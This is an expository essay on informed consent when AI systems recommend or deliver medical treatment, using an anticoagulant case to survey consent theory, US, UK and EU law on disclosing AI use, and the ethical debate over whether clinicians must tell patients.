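# Informed consent when AI systems plan and deliver medical treatment

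## What informed consent requires and where AI enters treatment

Informed consent is a competent person's voluntary authorization of a medical intervention, given after adequate disclosure and with adequate understanding. Doctors in most countries need it before they operate or prescribe, and an adult can refuse a treatment even if every specialist recommends it. The practice developed around a doctor and a patient, but artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now involved in treatment too. Some advise a doctor, some propose a diagnosis or a drug directly to the patient, and a few issue or adjust treatment themselves. An AI planner is a system that proposes what to do for a particular patient, to either the patient or a clinician.

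In atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of squeezing, so blood pools there and can clot. A clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots, lower the risk of stroke but can cause bleeding, which is often minor and occasionally fatal. An AI planner might review the record of a patient who feels fine, including age, kidney function, earlier bleeds and other medicines, and recommend an anticoagulant. If the drug prevents a stroke, nobody will know, but a serious bleed will be obvious. Two patients with the same risks of stroke and bleeding could reasonably choose differently.

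The knowledge gap is the difference between what a planner can work out about a treatment and what the patient or a reviewer can check. Patients have always faced one with their doctors. When an AI plans the treatment, the patient cannot redo its analysis, and the cardiologist may not be able to either.

### The elements of consent

The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* is the field's standard textbook, break informed consent into seven elements. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, set them out in this order:

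1. Competence is the ability to understand and decide. If the patient is delirious, a "yes" settles nothing and someone else has to make the decision.
2. Voluntariness means that the choice is the patient's own and not the product of coercion or manipulation. Without it, the consent expresses the will of whoever applied the pressure.
3. Disclosure covers material information, meaning whatever is significant enough to the decision that law or ethics requires the clinician to pass it on. A patient who hears about strokes and never about bleeding has agreed to half a treatment.
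4. A recommendation puts forward a plan. Without one the patient has a pile of facts and no professional judgment about what to do with them.
5. Understanding applies to both the disclosure and the recommendation. Where it fails, the patient decides about something other than what is going to happen.
6. A decision is a choice in favor of the plan. If nobody asks for one, silence after an explanation passes for agreement.
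7. Authorization gives the professional permission to carry the plan out. A patient may think the anticoagulant a good idea and still have given nobody leave to start it.

In the anticoagulant case, the planner supplies the recommendation and perhaps much of the disclosure. It can also affect the patient's understanding, if no one can explain why it recommended this drug, and voluntariness, if it presents the options in a way that steers the patient's choice.

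Beauchamp and Faden warn against setting the standard for each element of valid consent too high or too low, because requiring full disclosure and complete understanding would make consent impossible, while accepting any signature would make it worthless. If patients had to follow an AI model's internal computations, nobody could consent to its advice. Patients already take drugs whose pharmacology few of them understand.

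### Why medicine asks

Informed consent is slightly strange in that it lets a single non-expert veto what any number of experts recommend within their own field. Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys seven defenses of it, including trust in medicine and the prevention of abuse. Most of the dispute over AI concerns two others: protecting patients from harm and respecting their authority over their own bodies.

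The argument from protection is that a patient's veto will tend to prevent harm. Patients usually care more about their own welfare than their doctors do, and they know more about what they want from life. Doctors are sometimes negligent, or confident and wrong, and their training teaches them little about a particular patient's non-medical interests. A roofer with atrial fibrillation knows what a bleeding risk means for work on a ladder, and someone who nursed a parent after a stroke knows things about strokes that aren't in any medical record.

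But these premises only describe what usually happens, and so does the conclusion. Sometimes doctors and family all think a refusal is a mistake, and the patient later agrees. Eyal raises the prospect of highly reliable algorithms that predict which treatments a refusing patient would be glad to have had. If an AI planner could do that, protecting patients would become a reason to override some refusals.

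The second justification is that patients have authority over their own bodies, even when they choose badly. Doctors may not transfuse a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood on religious grounds, even to save the patient's life. Protecting the patient's health cannot explain this rule. Philosophers have tried to ground the patient's authority in autonomy, which in bioethics roughly means living by one's own plan, and in self-ownership, the idea that people have something like property rights in their bodies.

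Neither autonomy nor self-ownership fully explains informed consent. Suppose a surgeon performs an extra, experimental procedure on an anesthetized patient. This seriously wrongs the patient, even though it doesn't interfere with anything the patient was doing. Or suppose a man refuses a safe operation because he has misunderstood a medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal is hardly autonomous, but doctors still may not force him to have the operation. Self-ownership easily explains both cases, since treating someone's body without permission is a form of trespass. But it doesn't explain why doctors must inform patients, because property rights seldom entitle an owner to an explanation. The requirement to get consent seems to rest on something like ownership, and the requirement to inform on autonomy.

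A more accurate AI planner therefore weakens the argument that consent is needed to protect patients, at least where the patient's own judgment is worse than the machine's. It does not affect the argument that consent is needed because patients have authority over their own bodies. Anyone who thinks that good enough predictions could justify paternalism (interfering with a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good) has to hold either that the main purpose of consent is protection or that bodily authority can be overridden when enough is at stake.

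### From doctors deciding to patients deciding

For most of its history, Western medicine left treatment decisions to doctors, and one Hippocratic text advised physicians to "conceal most things from the patient". American courts gradually rejected this practice. Mary Schloendorff entered New York Hospital in 1908 and, by her account, agreed to an examination under ether but forbade an operation. Surgeons removed a tumor while she was unconscious. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that any mentally competent adult is entitled to decide "what shall be done with his own body", and treated the operation as a trespass on her person, not merely as negligence. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that responsibility lay with the doctors, whom it did not regard as the hospital's servants.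 Lombardo (2025), in *The Craze for Legal Proceedings*, found hospital records showing that her story was almost certainly true and that officials knew it.

Cardozo required the patient's permission but did not address what the patient must be told. A California appeals court took up that question in 1957, in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo had woken up with paralyzed legs after doctors injected a contrast agent into his aorta for an X-ray, and the doctors admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. Justice Bray wrote that a physician who withholds facts a patient needs for "an intelligent consent" is liable, though he left doctors some discretion in how they discuss risk with a frightened patient. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the surgeon, William Spence, put the risk of paralysis from a back operation at around one percent. He thought it bad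 practice to mention the risk, since patients might then decline surgery they needed. His patient, Jerry Canterbury, was nineteen and ended up on crutches. Judge Robinson described true consent as "the informed exercise of a choice" and refused to let the profession's own custom determine what doctors must disclose. The California court reversed Salgo's award and ordered a retrial, and a second jury found against Canterbury.

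### Authorization and the signed form

Canterbury's mother did sign a consent form. She signed it after the operation was over.

Her signature is an extreme case of a split found throughout the practice of informed consent. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argue that the term has two quite different meanings. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a patient with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorizes a professional to do something. The second is whatever satisfies the institution's rules, often a signed form.

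Authorizing treatment requires more than submitting to it. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders to a child who submits to a school principal's punishment, yielding to authority without giving permission. A person who authorizes an act uses their own right to give someone else permission and responsibility to act, and shares responsibility for what follows. On this account, disclosure is only a means, so a cardiologist with atrial fibrillation, who already understands the drug, could authorize an anticoagulant without anyone explaining it.

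Either kind of consent can exist without the other. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old donates a kidney to her badly injured twin after long, careful thought, in a state where the age of consent for surgery is twenty-one. She has fully authorized the operation, but her consent is legally void. For the reverse case, they cite a North Carolina statute that treated a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, whether or not the patient did.

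Doctors have sometimes understood informed consent as something closer to the form. In a 1982 survey by Louis Harris and Associates, which Beauchamp and Faden report, only 26 percent of American physicians said that informed consent had something to do with the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seem to have thought it meant giving the patient information. The figure may well have changed since then, but it would still be easy to treat an explanation as consent when a machine explains fluently.

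Institutions need rules for consent because a hospital can audit a form but not a state of mind. Faden and Beauchamp propose that, other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it yields more genuine authorizations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer that are not genuine. They accept that cost and efficiency may justify some departure from this standard, but put the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart from it.

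*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (Miller and Wertheimer, 2011) challenges the standard for clinical research. On this view, as Eyal summarizes the debate, consent can be valid when the researcher has treated the participant fairly, even if the participant's understanding remains poor. This is appealing where the professional knows far more than the patient, because consent then depends on how the professional acts rather than on what the patient understands. It is less clear what fair treatment requires when the professional cannot check the plan either.

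Long before anyone applied the point to AI, Faden and Beauchamp wrote that where or how a proposal originates is "a matter of indifference", so long as the patient authorizes it autonomously. If they are right, a patient's consent to a treatment plan is not invalid merely because an AI system produced the plan. Any objection has to show that the system's involvement damages something else, such as the patient's understanding or freedom from control.

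### Four roles for an AI system

How likely that damage is depends on what the system does, and AI can enter treatment in at least four ways.

AI can advise a clinician, who then decides. A decision-support system, for example, might flag a suspected stroke on a brain scan for a radiologist to confirm. Medical bodies have been most comfortable with this role. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) notes that the American Medical Association prefers the phrase "augmented intelligence", to stress that the software assists doctors and does not replace them. In the running example, the cardiologist reads the planner's advice, agrees with it and recommends the anticoagulant. The patient may never learn that a planner was involved. *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings* (Giacobello, 2025) describes AI here as a third party that enters the relationship at the moment of consent.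 It points out that the doctor owes the patient an explanation, part of which depends on a system whose own programmers often cannot reconstruct how it reached its answer.

An AI planner can also propose a plan directly to the patient, as a general-purpose chatbot does when someone types in a new diagnosis and asks what to do. The patient with atrial fibrillation might then arrive at the clinic already wanting an anticoagulant. A doctor still has to prescribe it, but the patient's first recommendation and first account of the risks will have come from a source with no clinical duty to them.

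In the third role, the system issues the treatment, as in Utah's trials of AI prescribing. A prescription can go out without a clinician first reviewing the particular patient and drug.

Finally, a treatment-delivery system carries out or adjusts treatment, as automated insulin pumps do when they change the dose in response to glucose readings. The equivalent for atrial fibrillation would be software that adjusts the anticoagulant dose as blood test results come in. No patient could approve every change, so one authorization has to cover a series of later decisions within stated limits, an arrangement known as continuing consent. This is compatible with Faden and Beauchamp's account, in which a person may authorize broadly, under general guidelines, or narrowly, for a single procedure.

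In their definition, however, the patient authorizes a professional. Authorization transfers responsibility as well as permission, and a pump or a prescribing program can receive only the permission. The responsibility has to go to a person or organization, whether that is the clinician who set the limits, the clinic, or the manufacturer. A patient who agrees to let the software adjust the dose, but cannot find out which of them has accepted responsibility, has given permission without completing the transfer of responsibility.

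## What the law requires patients to be told

### Two tests for material information

A cardiologist who recommends an anticoagulant knows more about the drug than they could explain in an appointment, so the law has to determine what they must disclose. Courts use two tests to decide which information is material. The physician-based test, which the Kansas Supreme Court used in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), requires a doctor to disclose what a reasonable practitioner would disclose in similar circumstances. The patient-based test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, the case about the undisclosed one percent risk of paralysis. Under this test, a risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person deciding about the treatment in the patient's circumstances, as far as the doctor knows or should know them. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports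 that American states are split roughly evenly between the two tests, though the tests can be hard to distinguish in practice.

For most patients with atrial fibrillation, the tests require the same disclosure, because any competent cardiologist mentions bleeding. The requirements might differ for the roofer. If cardiologists don't customarily discuss falls from ladders, the physician-based test may not require the doctor to mention them, but the patient-based test probably does, provided the doctor knows or should know what the patient does for a living.

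Neither test usually requires doctors to disclose much beyond information about the treatment. Most courts expect them to explain the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, the alternatives and the option of doing nothing, with the risks and benefits of each. Some states also limit the legal duty to surgery and other invasive procedures, so it may not apply there when a doctor prescribes anticoagulant tablets.

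The United Kingdom's Supreme Court adopted a patient-based test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to produce large babies. There was a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her this because the obstetrician thought women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy was left severely disabled. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

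*McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) limited doctors' duty to discuss alternative treatments. Neil McCulloch died after fluid compressed his heart, and his family argued that the cardiologist should have offered him an anti-inflammatory drug. The court held that professional standards determine which alternatives are reasonable. A doctor need not mention an option she considers unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion would support that judgment.

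Suppose an AI planner suggests a device that seals off the part of the heart where clots form, and the cardiologist rejects it for reasons that a responsible body of her colleagues would accept. Under *McCulloch*, she probably doesn't have to tell the patient about the device, even if the planner ranked it first.

### Causation

Showing that a doctor withheld something material is usually only part of a claim. As Cohen sets out the American rule, the patient must establish four things:

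1. The doctor failed to disclose a specific risk that the governing test covers.
2. That risk then materialized.
3. The patient, or a prudent person in the patient's position, would have decided differently after hearing about it.
4. No exception, such as an emergency, excuses the silence.

If a cardiologist prescribes an anticoagulant without mentioning bleeding and the patient has a serious bleed, the patient can easily show that the risk was not disclosed and that it caused harm. It is harder to show that the patient would have refused the drug if warned, because many people at high risk of a stroke would have taken it anyway, and the patient is testifying with hindsight. Montgomery succeeded partly because the court accepted that she would have chosen a caesarean. Her obstetrician's own explanation supported this, because she said she did not discuss the risk of shoulder dystocia since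 most women told about it would ask for a caesarean.

Now suppose the cardiologist explained the risk of bleeding but didn't say that an AI planner had recommended the drug. Using a planner is not itself a risk that materializes, so the patient would have to connect the planner to the bleed, perhaps by showing that it had failed to account for an earlier hemorrhage. The patient would then have to convince a jury that knowing about the planner would have changed the decision to take the drug. But a patient who knew might well have asked whether the cardiologist agreed with the recommendation, learned that she did, and taken the drug anyway. Cohen expects the need to prove causation to reduce the threat of liability in many AI cases, but he adds that even a remote threat of lawsuits has often prompted the medical profession to write guidelines.

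### Whether a doctor must mention the AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that the phrase "consent for medical AI" combines: whether the patient validly consented to the treatment, whether the AI's role was material to that decision, and whether the patient's data was processed lawfully. The patient in the anticoagulant case may have consented to the drug with a good understanding of its risks, but that doesn't settle whether the AI's role was material.

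Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, considers whether doctors must tell patients that an AI system helped choose their treatment. In his example, a doctor recommends surgery to a man with prostate cancer and carefully explains the risks, but does not mention that an AI system chose surgery over monitoring after analyzing the man's record. Existing doctrine did not address this situation, so Cohen reasons from older cases, as a common-law judge would.

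The simplest comparison is between the AI and the other things that inform a doctor's judgment, such as half-remembered lectures, journal articles and the outcomes of recent patients. Doctors don't have to tell patients about these, and most patients would find it odd if they did. On this view, neither test requires disclosure. The physician-based test is also harder to apply to a new technology, because there is no customary practice yet. Cohen's impression was that few doctors mentioned the simpler computer aids they already used.

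Cohen suggests a rule under which doctors would have to tell patients about an opaque AI system only if they lacked good grounds for trusting it, such as a regulator's review. Any reasonable patient would want to know if a doctor chose a drug by shaking a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, because nobody has any reason to believe the toy works. But doctors can have good grounds for trusting a treatment they don't fully understand. They recommended aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effects, and they rely on regulators' approval of drugs whose trials they have never read. Cohen also raises an objection to the rule, which is that if the aim is to make hospitals use tested systems, a legislature could simply require the testing.

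Cases about substitute surgeons give patients a better argument. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man with kidney stones signed a consent form that named Dr. Pirozzi, but two of Pirozzi's partners operated while he was off duty. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), Oklahoma's highest civil court held that a doctor needs the patient's consent before using a non-doctor for significant parts of an operation. A patient who came for a cardiologist's judgment could make a similar complaint if the cardiologist passed along an AI planner's judgment without examining it. Cohen says he would use this analogy if he had to argue for a breach, and he thinks it gets stronger the more automatically the doctor adopts the AI's advice. The analogy is still a stretch, because both cases concern who carried out an operation, and informed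 consent lawsuits seldom concern who made a diagnosis.

The surgical cases also appeal to claimants because they can support a claim for battery, which doesn't require proof of physical injury and so avoids much of the causation problem. In *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996), a Pennsylvania court allowed a battery claim after one surgeon started a back operation that the patient had agreed to only if another surgeon performed it. But battery requires touching the patient without permission, which recommending a tablet doesn't involve.

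Courts have also sometimes required doctors to disclose conflicts of interest. In *Moore v. Regents of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without mentioning that he meant to derive a cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests that may affect their judgment. A hospital ordinarily buys an AI system to improve care, so *Moore* is a poor comparison unless the hospital's aim was to save money. If a hospital had set its planner to favor the cheaper of two anticoagulants, a patient could reasonably want to know that. But the few rulings that required doctors to disclose insurers' incentives have had little influence on later law.

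The last comparison is with a doctor's qualifications. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996) that a surgeon's inexperience with a difficult kind of aneurysm was material. Some AI systems are designed to let a general practitioner do a specialist's work, and a patient might argue that such a doctor is unqualified without the AI. But the great majority of courts refuse to treat a doctor's experience as material, reasoning that only facts about the procedure count. A few states do allow a claim when a patient asks about credentials and the doctor misrepresents them. By analogy, a doctor who falsely denies having used AI is in a worse legal position than one who never mentions it.

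Cohen concludes that American law generally does not make doctors liable for failing to tell patients about AI. He thinks claims are more plausible when the system is opaque, has an outsized role in the decision, serves some goal other than the patient's health, or is involved in surgery. If the law were open to change, he would require disclosure where a hospital or insurer restricts the doctor's freedom to reject the AI's advice, and where the doctor lacks good reason to believe the advice is correct.

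This seems right about the cases, but the comparison with a journal article gets less convincing as planners do more of the work. Unlike an article, a planner can read the patient's record and name a drug. Cohen also points out that the patient-based test is circular here, because whether patients care about AI depends partly on how common they know it to be, which depends partly on whether doctors tell them.

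In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, Gerke and Simon (2025) still follow Cohen's reading five years later. They infer that doctors are even less likely to have a general duty to disclose software that records a visit and drafts the notes, since it plays no part in choosing treatment. But wiretapping laws may require the patient's consent to the recording. In *US v Hollern*, a chiropractor's patients had agreed to recordings for medical purposes, and he used them to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment. He was convicted under the federal wiretap statute. American patients may therefore have a stronger right to refuse to be recorded than to be told that software chose their drug.

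### Disclosure statutes in the United States

Some state legislatures have written disclosure duties of their own. The laws of California, Texas and Utah differ over who must tell the patient and when, but all three require only notice. None makes a doctor obtain the patient's consent to the use of AI. (Illinois has taken a different course with therapy, where it bans AI from treating patients.)

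California's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), in effect since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI (AI that produces text, speech or other content) to communicate with patients about their health. Each communication must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it, along with clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the start of a letter or email, throughout an online chat or video, and at both the start and end of an audio message. The law doesn't cover appointment reminders or bills.

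California's law doesn't require the disclaimer or the instructions if a licensed human provider has read and reviewed the communication. The law therefore covers unreviewed messages, not treatment decisions. An AI planner could choose the anticoagulant and write the letter explaining why, and the clinic could send that letter without mentioning AI if the cardiologist had read and reviewed it first. The statute doesn't define how careful the review must be.

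The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment from a patient's record, but they must both review the records the AI creates and tell their patients that they use AI. The law does not specify the wording or timing of this disclosure, so a general notice to all patients may be enough. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a knowing one, and licensing agencies can discipline a practitioner who breaks the law three or more times.

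A second Texas law, House Bill 149, took effect in January 2026 and is now part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). When AI is used "in relation to health care service or treatment", the provider must notify the patient or the patient's representative by the date the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be clear and in plain language, and can be a link to a web page.

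House Bill 149 seems to require notice whenever a provider uses AI in treatment, but the notice must say that the patient "is interacting with" an AI system, which isn't true of someone whose cardiologist consulted an AI planner in another room. A cautious Texas clinic will disclose anyway, since S.B. 1188 covers that case. Patients cannot sue under House Bill 149; only the attorney general can, after giving the provider 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty for a violation that can't be fixed is up to $200,000.

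Utah's first AI law, from 2024, required doctors and other licensed professionals to disclose generative AI before a patient interacted with it. *How the Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals* (2024), by the law firm McDermott, points out that doctors don't routinely announce the other technology they use, and questions why generative AI should be treated differently from an MRI scanner.

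The Utah Legislature narrowed the duty to disclose AI use in 2025. Under its *Required disclosures* (2025), licensed professionals must disclose their use of generative AI without being asked only in "high-risk" interactions. They must do so aloud at the start of a conversation or in writing before a written exchange. Alston & Bird, a law firm, describes high-risk interactions as those in which professionals collect sensitive information. Medical advice based on a patient's health data is a central example. A business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must also disclose this if the consumer clearly asks. The agreements for Utah's trials of AI prescribing include additional disclosure terms.

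These statutes might gradually also affect the courts' tests. If Texas doctors routinely disclose AI because S.B. 1188 requires it, a patient could cite their practice as evidence of what a reasonable doctor discloses. The patient would still have to prove causation.

### Italy and the European Union

Italy's disclosure duty is the broadest of those discussed here. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, read Article 7 of Law 132/2025 as requiring disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, whether or not the patient talks to the system and whether or not a doctor reviews its output. This gives patients a right to information, while their consent to the treatment itself comes under an older statute, Law 219/2017.

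Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is narrower and has applied since August 2, 2026. It covers systems that interact directly with people. The company that develops such a system, or markets it under its own name, must design it so that people know no later than their first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule therefore covers a patient who uses a hospital chatbot, but not one whose cardiologist consults an AI treatment planner. It does not require the patient's consent.

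The Act's stricter rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, which include most AI software that informs diagnosis or treatment. These rules require risk management, human oversight and automatic logs, among other things. The EU has postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Santangelo and colleagues report that the rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI-enabled medical devices. Until the August date, regulators assess these devices under the existing medical device regulation alone.

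### Rights to an explanation and to human review

Telling patients that AI was involved does not explain why it recommended a particular drug. Two European provisions go further, but both exclude much of ordinary medicine.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the main cases where it permits such decisions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. These decisions can use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The GDPR, unlike the disclosure statutes, can therefore require a patient's agreement to the automation itself.

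But once a cardiologist reviews the planner's advice and decides, the decision is no longer solely automated. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation. The problem is worse if the doctor approves whatever the planner recommends. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning may cover a planner whose advice a doctor rarely questions, but a medical recommendation that the patient can refuse differs considerably from a rejected loan.

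Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision. It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which in health care means things like emergency triage and eligibility for public services. A treatment planner would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device, which is a separate category. Ankolekar is therefore probably too generous in treating the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations. Where the right does apply, the hospital may struggle to honor it before December 2027, because the rules on documentation and logs have been postponed until then. Neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation of a medical decision must contain, as Ankolekar also notes.

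### The anticoagulant example

The columns below compare two ways the same recommendation can reach a patient. In the first, the cardiologist consults the planner, agrees with it and explains the drug in person. In the second, the clinic's generative chatbot recommends the drug in messages that nobody reviews.

| Law | Cardiologist explains the drug | Clinic's chatbot recommends the drug |
|---|---|---|
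| US case law | Bleeding risk and alternatives, where the duty covers prescriptions; probably not the planner | The same, with a stronger argument for disclosing the AI |
| UK case law | Material risks and reasonable alternatives; the planner only if its role is itself material | The same, with a stronger argument for disclosing the AI |
| California AB 3030 | Nothing about the planner | Disclaimer throughout the chat and instructions for reaching a human |
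| Texas S.B. 1188 and House Bill 149 | Notice of AI use under S.B. 1188; House Bill 149 is unclear | Notice by the date the service begins |
| Utah | Nothing, since the patient doesn't interact with the AI | Written notice before the chat starts |
| Italy, Article 7 | Notice of AI use | Notice of AI use |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Nothing | The chatbot must make clear that it is AI |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably no right to an explanation | Probably no right to an explanation |
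| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably does not apply | May apply if the system effectively makes the decision alone |

Much less of this applies when a patient asks a general-purpose chatbot at home. The health care duties in California and Texas fall on care providers. Utah's general rule requires an honest answer only if the patient clearly asks whether the chatbot is AI, and only in a consumer transaction. Article 50 applies in Europe, but most people who open a chatbot already know it is AI. None of these disclosure laws requires the company that runs the chatbot to mention the risk of bleeding. That duty falls on the doctor the patient later asks for a prescription.

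## Whether there is a moral duty to disclose and a right to refuse

A cardiologist who consults an AI planner, agrees with its recommendation and prescribes an anticoagulant without telling the patient about the AI has probably broken no law, except in a few places such as Texas and Italy. She may still have wronged the patient, though. Many ethicists think so, and Frank Ursin and co-authors wrote that this kind of silence "may amount to a form of deceit".

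In *Data over dialogue*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley argued that clinicians must disclose AI treatment recommendations, partly so that patients can refuse them. He rejects that claim, which he calls the disclosure thesis, in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024). There he argues that a clinician who says nothing has not done something wrong, without denying that telling patients might be wise, or even the best thing to do.

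His article covers only decision-support systems that are "locked", meaning they stop learning before they are used with patients. He considers four arguments for disclosure, based on risk, materiality, autonomy and patients' rights, and finds none of them convincing.

### Risk

The argument from risk treats AI as a source of danger that patients should be able to accept or decline:

1. Patients have a right to decide whether to accept medical practices that carry substantial risks to their health.
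2. AI decision support carries such risks.
3. Patients cannot decide about risks they don't know of.
4. So clinicians must tell patients when they use AI, and what the risks are.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener is one of its main defenders. Hatherley reports that the case for the second premise rests on three dangers. Attackers can feed a system doctored data to cause errors. A system that did well in testing may do worse in a new hospital or as the patients change. It may also work less well for some ethnic groups. Clinicians may miss the resulting errors because they can't see how the system reached its answer and because people grow less vigilant as they get used to automation. On this argument, the cardiologist would have to describe the specific risks, not just mention that the clinic uses AI.

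Hatherley thinks the danger from attacks is exaggerated. People who tamper with medical data are more likely to be seeking insurance money than trying to hurt patients, and simple detectors are very good at spotting the fakes. Ransomware has already shut down operating theatres, yet nobody expects surgeons to warn patients about it. He also sees a double standard on bias, since doctors have racial and other biases that they don't disclose. Kiener answers that bias in software is harder to detect. Hatherley responds that experts tend to distrust algorithms and prefer their own judgment, so a doctor may be more likely to act on her own bias than on the machine's. Doctors do both, and which is more likely probably depends on the doctor and the task.

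His most important objection is that asking patients to accept the risk of an unreliable system takes responsibility away from the hospitals, regulators and developers who can do something about it. If a planner performs badly for patients with kidney disease, for example, the hospital should fix it, restrict it or stop using it.

This is a good objection to using disclosure in place of testing, but some risk remains after testing. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, point out that no diagnostic system will be perfectly accurate in practice, and that it can be ethical to introduce one once it is as good as the average physician. Some patients will therefore get wrong diagnoses from well-tested systems. Similarly, doctors have to warn patients that anticoagulants can cause bleeding, even when the drugs are well tested.

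The comparison with bleeding is limited because the drug adds a risk that the patient would not otherwise face, whereas the planner's errors mostly replace the doctor's. If cardiologists make fewer mistakes with the planner than without it, using it lowers the patient's overall risk. The argument would then imply that doctors who work without the planner should disclose that. It supports disclosing the use of AI only when the AI raises the particular patient's risk or makes it more uncertain. A cardiologist who knows that the planner's developers tested it on few people with severe kidney disease should tell a patient with that condition that the evidence is limited, just as she should if the drug's trials had excluded such people.

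### Materiality

Jessica Findley and co-authors defend a different argument, which is the only one of the four that makes silence a defect in the consent itself:

1. Clinicians must disclose information that is material to the patient's decision.
2. Information is material if disclosing it would lead a substantial number of patients to decide differently.
3. Learning that AI had informed a recommendation would lead a substantial number of patients to decide differently.
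4. So clinicians must disclose it.

Hatherley begins with Cohen's point that doctors don't disclose the lectures and journal articles behind their advice. He then disputes the second premise. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their decisions on learning that their doctor was gay, but this would not oblige gay doctors to tell them. He also disputes the third premise, because experiments have shown that people avoid algorithms, but not that they avoid professionals who use them. Even if patients did avoid such professionals, he argues, this might be unreasonable, because people avoid algorithms even when the algorithms outperform humans.

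The example of the gay doctor shows that patients' reactions are not enough to make a fact material, but not that they are irrelevant. A doctor's sexuality has no bearing on whether an anticoagulant is a good idea, while the source of a recommendation affects how much weight it deserves.

Some objections to AI are also rational. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) discuss patients who don't want their doctors to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They note that patients may have good reason to doubt that a model works for them if little of the data used to develop or test it came from groups they belong to.

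Other patients have reasons that most people wouldn't share but that doctors must still respect. Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, gives the example of someone who avoids AI because they fear it will put people out of work. If the cardiologist knows that her patient feels this way, she has a reason to mention the planner, whether or not a reasonable person would want to know about it. Usually she won't know, and Pruski observes that the patient may not ask because it hasn't occurred to them that AI could be involved.

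### What patients say they want

Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) summarizes recent polling in which 63 percent of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified if AI were used in their care. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly.

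Findley's argument needs more evidence than this, because someone can dislike AI, want to be told when it is used, and still take the drug. A better test would be to tell a random half of patients that an AI planner had recommended their anticoagulant, give all patients the same information otherwise, and compare how many in each group accepted the drug.

A small Belgian study shows how unsettled patients' views can be. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 patients with localized prostate cancer (average age 67) and described to them a tool that would combine blood tests, medical history and MRI scans to judge whether a patient needed a biopsy. About 71 percent agreed that AI could improve the diagnosis of prostate cancer, but only 45 percent wanted such tools in their own care. Another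 45 percent were uncertain, and 10 percent (five people) did not want them. Of the 28 who were uncertain or unwilling, about half were highly concerned about losing human connection, and nearly as many were highly concerned about who would be accountable for errors.

The researchers then interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians, individually or in groups. The patients wanted a doctor to be accountable for the decision, and one said that responsibility "must not be left unclear". Participants seemed to find mistakes by AI less acceptable than mistakes by physicians. Some patients wanted more information so that they could stay involved, while others preferred to leave complicated matters to the doctor. A single rule for how much to tell patients would therefore suit some of them badly.

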